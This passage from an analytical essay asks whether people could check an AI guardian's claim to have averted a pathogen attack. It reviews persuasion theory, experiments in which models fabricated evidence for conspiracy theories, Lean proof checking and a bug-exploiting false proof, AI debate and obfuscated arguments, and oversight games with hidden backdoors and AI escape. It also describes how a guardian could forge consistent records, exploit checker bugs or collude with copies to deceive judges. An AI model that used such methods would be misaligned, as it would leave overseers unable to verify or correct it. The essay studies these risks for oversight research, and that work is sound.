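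The theory probably exaggerates how easily careful people are misled, because its listeners neither allow for the persuader's freedom to invent a story after seeing the data nor discount stories from biased speakers. Suspicious principals could demand that the guardian's reading fit five times as well as their own, which would cut the limit in the 8 per cent case from 62.5 to 12.5 per cent. Three additional ambiguous documents would then remove the limit, so a stricter standard helps little against a huge record.

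Asking the guardian to predict documents nobody has collected yet would help more, since a story made to fit the old ones may fail on the new ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when a persuader can revise the story as new data arrive, the data sometimes constrain the persuader but can also give them more freedom.

### When an honest disclosure backfires

One person may disclose the data and another interpret them. In *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, Jain (2023) studies an honest researcher who publishes evidence about a policy and a politician who wants voters to support the policy whatever the evidence. A voter starts out 40 per cent confident that the policy is good and will support it if that confidence reaches 50 per cent.

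Suppose the researcher runs a perfect experiment, which gives favourable evidence if the policy is good and unfavourable evidence if it is bad. The evidence is unfavourable. The voter thought there was a 60 per cent chance of this, so the researcher's correct explanation has a fit of 60 per cent. The politician replies that a good policy would always produce unfavourable evidence and a bad one would produce it two thirds of the time. The voter prefers this explanation because its fit is 80 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3). It raises the voter's confidence that the policy is good from 40 to 50 per cent, and the voter supports the policy even though the evidence shows that it is bad.

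Jain gives the voter 2 points for supporting a good policy, 0 for supporting a bad one and 1 for opposing either. With no evidence, the voter opposes the policy and gets 1 point. With full disclosure, the voter always supports it and gets an average of 0.8 points.

The researcher can do better with a vaguer experiment that always gives unfavourable evidence when the policy is bad and gives it half the time when the policy is good. The honest explanation then fits unfavourable evidence as well as the politician's best story does, and Jain assumes that the voter sides with the researcher in a tie. The voter's average rises to 1.2 points, although the experiment reveals less.

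This surprising result depends on the voter's initial confidence in the policy. If it was below one third, no story could raise their confidence to 50 per cent after a perfect experiment, and full disclosure would be best. The voter also gives the researcher and the politician equal credit, though the researcher designed the experiment and the politician plainly wants a particular answer.

Jain's solution relies on an honest party controlling the experiment, so it does not suit principals dealing with a guardian, which might both produce the data and interpret them. The example still shows that opening a file can leave people worse off if the most persuasive interpreter is also the least honest.

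Adding a second interpreter with the opposite aim may not solve the problem. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider two persuaders, one who wants to raise the listener's belief and one who wants to lower it. A story that raises belief in a plot from 5 to 50 per cent can give the record a probability of at most 10 per cent. The rival can always beat it by saying that the record would have looked this way whether or not anyone was plotting. That story gives the record a probability of 100 per cent and leaves belief at 5 per cent.

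A listener who is open to every reading therefore ends up with the same belief they started with, whether the claim is true or false. Competition protects the principals from being misled by ambiguous records but also stops them from learning anything from them. Anyone who proposes to have two AIs debate before a human judge has to explain how the debate would avoid this.

A rival who insists on the exact truth restrains the persuader even less. In the entrepreneur example, a persuader facing an open-minded investor can raise the estimate for the next company to 99 per cent if the rival defends the true model, but only to 76 per cent if the rival tells whatever story best supports the correct estimate of 57 per cent. The principals could hardly rely on the second kind of rival, though, because they would have to trust someone willing to give them false explanations.

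### Forged records

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit assumes that the persuader cannot alter or fabricate the data, and a persuader who can do so does not need a clever interpretation.

Human organisations do falsify and destroy records, but they rarely control every record that could expose them. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency examined letters that seemed to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. Its inspectors compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the letters were not authentic. In 2005 CIA officers destroyed videotapes of interrogations, but cables about the interrogations survived, and Senate staff later read them.

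A CIA forger who wanted to credit harsh interrogation with Padilla's arrest would have had to make the interrogation appear to come first. The forger could not have redated the arrest to the autumn, because the FBI had its own records and newspapers had reported it in June. Redating the interrogation to the spring would have meant rewriting months of cables and relying on everyone who had been in the room to keep quiet. If ten outside records each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a forgery, it would go undetected only about 11 per cent of the time.

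A guardian might leave no records outside its control. If it ran the air sensors, laboratories, police databases and archives, all the documents the principals opened could agree with one another and still describe a plot that never existed. Even if the principals considered this full disclosure, they could not know whether the guardian had withheld the real observations or never recorded them. They also could not count on a leak. Officials at an agency may refuse to forge a document or may tell a journalist about it, as Snowden did with the NSA's programmes, but copies of one AI might all behave alike.

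In this case, people could be as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, mainly because the guardian would control the records. A government ministry that owned every sensor and archive could also forge a consistent history, although it would need many loyal clerks and would make more mistakes. Greater intelligence would let a guardian forge more records with fewer contradictions, and perhaps tamper with instruments it did not own.

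Governments could reduce the danger by giving some sensors and laboratories to a separate body and having it store copies of the guardian's records as the guardian makes them. The copies would stop the guardian from rewriting old entries, but not from making false ones. Only an independent measurement could expose a false entry, and only if it concerned something human instruments can detect. They can detect a virus in a sample, but they probably can't check the guardian's reading of forty people's intentions.

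### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

There is little direct evidence on how people would respond to records an AI had forged. Researchers have mostly tested what AI can achieve in conversation, sometimes with invented facts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The average effect, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

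Models persuaded people most with facts, or what looked like facts. Models that the researchers told to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate overall, but almost 30 per cent were inaccurate under the most persuasive conditions. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to use fabricated information made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. They look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

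*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller effects in a presidential election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was over 10 points in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which most voters presumably had weaker opinions.

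Scientific American reported that models that gave no evidence were less persuasive in these experiments too. Most claims were accurate, but models that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all the countries studied, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and were offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did, and coaching narrowed the gap only slightly. The gap vanished when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, so its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could deliver. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down.

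The participants could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### People who heard the false side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments most relevant to premise 4, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

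In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects. Across the experiments, the results of arguing for a conspiracy theory were as follows:

| Model | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief (points out of 100) |
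|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The last four models were allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory fell with GPT-5.2 because it mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Among the other three, more false claims did not mean more persuasion, since the model that made the fewest had the largest effect.

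GPT-4o could also mislead people while making few false statements. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it sometimes refused to promote the theory, but it still raised belief on average by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This method resembles the false interpretations that Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe, and checking each statement separately would not expose it.

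If an AI can move people's beliefs about as far towards falsehood as towards truth, a change of belief is poor evidence of which one it argued for. Only very large changes were informative. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Someone who was 30 per cent confident that the AI was arguing for the truth, and then moved that far, should become nearly 50 per cent confident.

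The effects were easy to reverse when somebody else knew the truth. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, and people then believed the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. This is encouraging for claims about chemtrails, which independent experts have investigated. A false claim of prevention would be much harder to correct if only the guardian had seen the evidence.

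### How far the experiments fall short

None of this comes close to showing that an AI could convince anyone of anything. The typical effect was 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, and Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided. The effects also faded. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The participants were members of the public who could not consult experts or spend a month checking the claims, as an oversight committee could.

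More powerful models may be more persuasive, but the 2025 data suggest that progress from size alone would be slow, at about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Better training methods made a larger difference, and nobody knows how persuasive models could become. Any estimate of a superintelligence's persuasiveness based on this trend would be a guess, and could be too high or too low.

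The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks the findings are good news. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he argues that the models succeeded by giving reasons and evidence, and that people would stop trusting models that turned out to be unreliable. But people lose trust in this way only when they discover the lies. They may never discover that a claim of prevention is false, and the participants in the 2026 experiments did not notice the falsehoods by themselves.

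General suspicion is a poor substitute for checking. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that, in an experiment, ChatGPT had less success talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the suspicion made people less likely to accept a well-supported view. Principals who distrusted everything a guardian said would reject more of its true claims as well as more of its false ones.

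Premise 4 requires only that the AI be equally persuasive whether its claims are true or false, not that it can convince anyone of anything. If a speaker moves every listener by only 12 points, but equally far for true and false claims, being moved is no evidence that a claim is true. The experiments support this more modest version of the premise for people who hear one side of a subject and have no chance to check it, but not for reviewers who can look for dates, find earlier reports or run their own tests.

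### Whether a persuasive guardian would want to mislead

One reply is that being able to persuade people does not give a guardian a motive to mislead them. A very persuasive barrister may still be honest, and GPT-5.2 presumably could have argued for the conspiracy theories but mostly declined to. A guardian might be superhumanly persuasive and use that skill only to explain true things clearly.

The reply is correct, but the principals still have to decide how strongly their own conviction counts as evidence. Suppose they start out 30 per cent confident in a claim, and the guardian can convince them 90 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. An honest guardian would never make a false claim, while a dishonest one would make it whenever that was useful. If the principals think there is a 10 per cent chance that the guardian is dishonest, the chance that they would be convinced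 if the claim were false is 9 per cent. Being convinced should then raise their confidence to about 81 per cent. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance of dishonesty, their confidence should rise only to 46 per cent.

If the guardian is a clumsy liar that convinces people of only 20 per cent of its false claims, being convinced should raise the principals' confidence to about 79 per cent, even with a 50 per cent chance that the guardian is dishonest. Their own judgment filters out most of the false claims. An expert persuader convinces them of 90 per cent of its false claims, the same share as of its true ones, so how confident they should be after being convinced depends almost entirely on how much they trusted the guardian beforehand.

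Principals could look for evidence of honesty in the guardian's behaviour elsewhere, for example by asking it to promote falsehoods and seeing whether it refuses. GPT-5.2 would have done well on such a test, but it had nothing to gain from convincing people that the government was spraying them from aeroplanes. A guardian might lose its mandate if people didn't believe it had saved them.

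## Checking a claim one could not have produced

If the guardian can make people equally confident in true and false claims, the principals need a checker. Premise 5 is that no trustworthy checker of sufficient ability is available. A checker does not have to be about as clever as the guardian, at least in mathematics, though the assumption that it does makes the premise sound plausible.

### Seventeen million lines

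The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that no readable paper came with it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 100 pages every working day would need about ten years to finish.

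Other people confirmed the proof in a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checking programs accepted the result. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these programs took about 28 minutes on a powerful computer and another just over three minutes.

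A formal proof is one that has been checked, usually by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Every step must follow one of a fixed set of rules, and a program can check that it does regardless of the step's purpose. A proof of a false statement must break a rule somewhere, so a program that works correctly and checks every step will reject it. Claude needed great ability to find the proof, but that ability would not help it get a false proof past such a program. In the terms used earlier, *b*, the chance of accepting a false claim, is close to zero whatever the claimant does.

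People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is two lines long and uses definitions that experts had already vetted, but it can be much harder. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero. He also discusses a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully.

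The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written by someone else in a different programming language. The disproof was invalid. It exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

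The logician Lawrence Paulson drew a pessimistic lesson, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. De Moura, who created Lean, was more optimistic, because fooling both programs had required two separate bugs, and nanoda's current version no longer had its bug when somebody reported the one in Lean. Both points seem fair. A second checker makes cheating harder, but it protects much less against someone who can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both programs than it does against an honest mistake.

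*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. This guarantee holds if the set theory used in the proof is consistent and the software running the checker works properly. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of programmer Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

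Versions of Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote one of the programs that confirmed it. This would be alarming if people had to take Claude's word for either, but they could check that program themselves. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, also mentions a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

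Most people who accept a result checked in Lean are arguably still relying on authority, but one that is unusually easy to test, since anybody with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes such results, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He is right that a successful check does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. For that, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page guide, which was still unfinished in late November.

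The proof also turned out to be much longer than necessary. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein and others confirmed that it proves the same theorems.

A checker can therefore check a claim from a far more capable claimant, provided the claimant can present its reasons so that the checker can test every step.

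### Why the same method fails for a plot

A guardian could write a Lean proof that its air samples, its purchase records and its model of the forty people involved imply a 93 per cent chance of the pathogen being released. A checking program could confirm every line, which would rule out mistakes in the arithmetic.

The proof would still depend on its starting assumptions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians accepted long before anyone wrote the proof. The guardian would also have to assume that the sensors were accurate and that its model describes how these people behave.

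Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A reader who doubts them can turn to the Lean code, which proves the theorem without extra assumptions. The guardian's counterfactual claims differ because they may rest on hypotheses that mathematics cannot prove, such as that a courier would not have panicked.

"The plotters would have released the pathogen" also has no agreed formal definition, so somebody would have to write one and decide how similar the imagined world without the raid must be to the real one. If the guardian wrote the definition, it could prove a theorem that did little to answer the principals' question.

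### Questioning a stronger party

Computer scientists have also studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier picks some of the questions at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them.

A standard illustration uses a colour-blind man with two balls that look the same to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she is always right. If they are identical, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If she does answer correctly 20 times in a row, he has strong evidence of a difference he cannot see. Her better eyesight would not help her pass the test if she were lying.

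This method is surprisingly powerful. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises two of the main results. A verifier with limited time can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if running it would take exponentially long. For any problem whose solutions are quick to check, a prover can encode a solution so that the verifier learns something useful by reading only three randomly chosen bits of it.

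Both results apply only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. They no longer hold if the computation can consult a black box, a source of answers whose workings the verifier cannot examine. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, and assessing forty people's intentions requires a lot of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a scheme of this kind, called AI debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They keep breaking the dispute into smaller questions until they reach one the judge can settle directly.

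Suppose one AI has written a long computer program and another is looking for faults in it. The critic says that a particular function gives the wrong result. The author replies that the function relies on a standard library, and cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the company runs a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version number and decide who is right, without understanding the rest of the program.

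Debate could greatly reduce the work of checking an argument. By the earlier figures, reading an argument with a billion simple steps would take 100 people their whole careers. But if a rival AI knows where the mistake is, it can identify the half of the argument that contains it, then the half of that half, and so on. After 30 rounds, a person has only one step to check.

This is also how debate might avoid the stalemate in which each persuader offers a reading of the whole record and the listener learns nothing. Debaters have to reduce their disagreement to something the judge can look up, and if they cannot, the judge still has to choose between competing readings.

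Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, a longer argument need not require more human judgements. To train an AI to draft contracts, for example, people might need to judge only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. But the AI must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check given enough time. A guardian whose reasons could not be written out this way would not meet this condition.

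### When neither side can find the mistake

The halving method works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could prevent this, a problem now known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

The clearest example concerns a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, and supports this by dividing all the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding them. The honest debater has to challenge one range, and will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor. If the mistake is in one of ten parts at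 each of six levels, a debater who chooses at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that obfuscated arguments emerged in Barnes's earlier experiments as well as in theory.

A guardian's case against the plotters could easily have this form. A rival AI might be confident from its own study that the plotters would have given up. The guardian could answer with a billion small inferences, each plausible, whose errors add up to the wrong conclusion. The rival would know that the argument was wrong but couldn't show the judge a specific error.

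### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a different set of rules in 2025 and corrected them in July 2026. One AI, Alice, is the prover. The other, Bob, now only has to estimate probabilities rather than find the mistake.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim at issue is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
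3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new figure for the original claim. If the figure has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses in proportion to the change.
4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat the process with that one, for higher stakes.
5. In the last round a human judges the remaining small claim, and the rules score Bob's probability against the answer.

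Suppose Bob gives the plot a 40 per cent chance of having gone ahead, and Alice says this is too low. If his answers about the subclaims imply 60 per cent, she gains 0.2 times the stake for that round. If they imply 30 per cent, she loses 0.1 times the stake.

Under these rules Alice no longer gains much by hiding a mistake where nobody can find it, because to win a lot she would have to know where Bob is badly wrong. If she offers ten subclaims and one is false, but neither side knows which, Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true while remaining certain that one is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01.

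Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, an Alice who knows the answers and argues in a suitable way can almost always expect at least a certain payoff, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can hold her average payoff to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right. An Alice who is right half the time would earn about half as much. The people training the AIs could therefore tell from her average payoff whether the training had worked.

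The "suitable way" is an assumption called stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. In the paper's example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change this conclusion, so ρ is 4, whether there are 60 studies or 6,000. By contrast, if a conclusion needs 100 separate claims all to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1 per cent doubt about each could be enough to overturn it.

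The paper's first version defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong, as in the examples above, rather than the probability given the other subclaims.

Without stability, false arguments still lose on average, but some true ones also lose. An honest Alice may know a claim is true but have only a delicate argument for it, which Bob can defeat by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense for training an AI. It helps less when principals want to know whether a guardian saved them, because a rejected claim might still be true.

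The theorems have other limits. They concern average payoffs, so they do not guarantee the right verdict in any one debate. Alice must offer only a few subclaims at a time, because the proven bound on Bob's extra computing effort grows at least eightfold with each added subclaim. The scoring also treats the human's judgement in the last round as correct.

### Success rates in four games

These proofs describe ideal players. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in games where one side, the "Guard", tried to catch or see through the other, the "Houdini", and measured how each side's results changed with its general ability.

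They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. They took ratings for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and worked out separate ratings for skill at each role in each game. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest Houdini had a general rating 400 points above the first Guard.

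| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify a secret killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two AIs have argued for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

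The debate figure is probably the least impressive, even though it looks the best, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A favourable verdict from a judge who is right 51.7 per cent of the time should raise the principals' confidence in a claim from 30 per cent to about 31 per cent.

Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from fitted curves rather than observing them. They assumed that people would use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, and the percentages are for the number of checks that gave the best chance of success.

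Some of the measured results were more encouraging. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. So at least among these models, greater general ability did not always mean greater skill at deceiving an overseer.

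The table is a poor basis for predicting a guardian's prospects, because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the overseers were other AIs, and the Houdinis were deceptive because the researchers told them to be. Engels and colleagues expect success rates to fall further when the system under oversight is stronger. But their formula always gives the weaker player some chance of winning, such as 1 in 101 when it is 800 points behind in the game's ratings. Curves fitted with this formula therefore could not show a gap at which checking became impossible, even if there were one.

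The researchers could also score the games, because they knew who the killer was, which answer was true and where the backdoor was. In the wargames, another AI decided whether the escape had succeeded. Nobody could similarly score an overseer's claim about whether the plotters would have gone ahead, or a forecast about an action nobody took.

### Dividing up the pathogen claim

Both debate and Lean work by dividing a claim into parts, so it is worth dividing the guardian's. "We stopped a pathogen release that would have killed ten million people" implies at least these four things:

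| Part of the claim | What people could do themselves | Where the checking ends |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory existed | Visit it, question the landlord, look up deliveries of equipment | Observation |
| The pathogen was viable | Grow a sample in their own laboratory and test it on human cells | Observation |
| Its makers meant to release it | Read their messages, question them, look for equipment to spread it | Judgement, with some observations to support it |
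| Nothing else would have stopped them | Ask the police and other agencies what they already knew | Judgement |

Police can check whether the laboratory exists through ordinary investigation. A guardian might have planted the evidence, but faking a laboratory requires a building, a lease and deliveries, which leave traces in records kept by people the guardian may not control.

Testing the pathogen takes specialists and a secure facility, but the specialists don't need to know how the guardian found the freezer. The test would not confirm the figure of ten million deaths, which depends on how the disease spreads among people. Nobody would test that directly, so experts would have to estimate it from similar diseases.

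Courts routinely decide what people intended, and observations can help a great deal. A message that sets a date for the release would be strong evidence, and so would one in which the only person who could operate the sprayer says he is leaving. A second AI could be most useful for finding the one message in ten million that undermines the guardian's account, which a person could then read. Even so, the plotters might have changed their minds the night before, and even they may not know whether they would have.

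For the most part, observations can only weaken the claim that no one else would have stopped them. If the records show that the police were already watching the building, the guardian's intervention may have been unnecessary, as the phone records may have been in Moalin's case. The claim remains uncertain even if the records show nothing of the kind, because a neighbour might have complained the next day.

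Suppose that, even with a viable culture, the principals would see a 70 per cent chance that its makers meant to release it and, if they did, a 50 per cent chance that nothing else would have stopped them. Their confidence in the whole claim cannot exceed 35 per cent (0.7 × 0.5), however well the laboratory tests go. But if the culture is harmless yeast, their confidence should drop to zero. The tests are well worth doing because they make a guardian's easiest lies very risky.

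A debate could go further than the tests, up to a point. Suppose the rival AI says that a landlady had reported a strange smell and that the police would have found the laboratory within a week. The principals can look up her report. The guardian replies that the officer on duty ignored most such reports, and they can look up his record too. Eventually the AIs reach the question of whether this officer would have followed up this report, and no record can settle that. The judge has to give an opinion, which the rules treat as the truth.

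At best, debate tells the principals what they would have concluded after a very long and careful inquiry. That may be the most anyone can ask for when the question is what would have happened, and it is the most the reviewers of the CIA's programme could offer. If people tend to make the same mistake about plotters, the debate will repeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human error among the problems that remain.

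The claim also suits prover-estimator debate poorly, because all four parts must be true. By the paper's definition, ρ is therefore 4, the worst possible value for a claim with four parts. If Alice split every subclaim in the same way for ten rounds, training might need something like a million debates (4¹⁰) to produce a clear signal, which is no better than picking subclaims at random. Many separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion would suit the method better, so a guardian might do better to argue about intent from fifty independent signs than from one long chain of inference.

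None of this distinguishes a guardian's claim from a spy agency's, since the agency's claim divides into the same parts and checking it ends in the same places. The two would differ if the guardian's reasons for thinking that the plotters would have gone ahead could not be broken down into judgements that people are competent to make. In the last round of the debate, the judge would then face a question on which people have no useful opinion.

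### Who the second AI would be

Debate changes what premise 5 requires, because neither AI has to be trustworthy as long as each gains when the other loses and the judge can settle the final question. But the opponent must be very capable. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the opponent, Bob, uses somewhat more computing effort than Alice and can draw on her abilities. The principals could not expect the same protection if the opponent were an old, well-understood AI far less capable than the guardian.

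The simplest opponent of equal ability would be a copy of the guardian. The debate would reward each for beating the other, but they might share an interest outside it, such as the renewal of the guardian's mandate. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. An AI from another company would be less likely to share the guardian's aims, though it might have learned from much the same data and make some of the same mistakes. The Collatz episode shows that separate authorship gives only partial protection. A guardian that could study two checkers might look for false claims that both would miss.

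Governments have never had a fully trustworthy checker for spy agencies either, and have relied on people with their own information and their own reasons to speak. The FBI had its own record of Padilla's arrest, which the CIA could not alter. Journalists found that British intelligence had supplied the tip about Headley. These checks worked even though the journalists knew far less about intelligence than the NSA did, because they needed only a fact that the agency had left out of its account.

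Such people can be unreliable themselves. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and American officials used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no such laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made them up. In the end, his honesty mattered less than other people's ability to check his story, although they checked it too late to prevent the war.

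A second AI that read only the guardian's files would match the guardian in ability but would lack the independent information that made the FBI and the journalists useful. It could find contradictions and bad reasoning, but a consistent forgery would mislead it too. The principals would do better to give it a separate operator and access to the independent sensors and laboratories described earlier. They could then compare the two AIs' reports on matters that people can observe, and send human inspectors wherever the reports differ. This would be expensive, as rival intelligence services are, but no theorem shows that it is impossible.

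A second AI would help much less in judging whether anyone else would have stopped the plotters. Two agencies that disagree about the date of an arrest can check the court's records, but no record shows whether a landlady's complaint would have led to a raid. If two AIs disagree about that, and their reasons are too complex for people to follow, the principals can see that at least one is wrong but may have no way to tell which. If the AIs agree, the principals have two forecasts instead of one, and how much they should believe them depends on whether each AI is reporting what it really thinks.

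## Trusting the claimant when the claim cannot be checked

If the principals had good reason to think that a guardian always reports what it believes, they would not need to follow its reasoning or find a rival AI that could. They could ask it whether the plotters would have released the pathogen and trust its answer. Most of the argument for a difference in kind would then no longer apply, though an honest answer about an event that never happened may be weaker evidence than it seems.

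### What an honest guardian could say

Honesty means saying what one believes, and truthfulness means saying what is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and others, illustrates the difference with a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee, who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes, is also honest.

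The paper proves that, in suitable settings, honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. This condition is demanding because the observations must rule out every answer but one. It is hard to see what a guardian could observe to completely rule out that the courier would have panicked on the way to the release. So even an honest guardian with an excellent model of the plotters would sometimes claim to have prevented a release that would never have happened.

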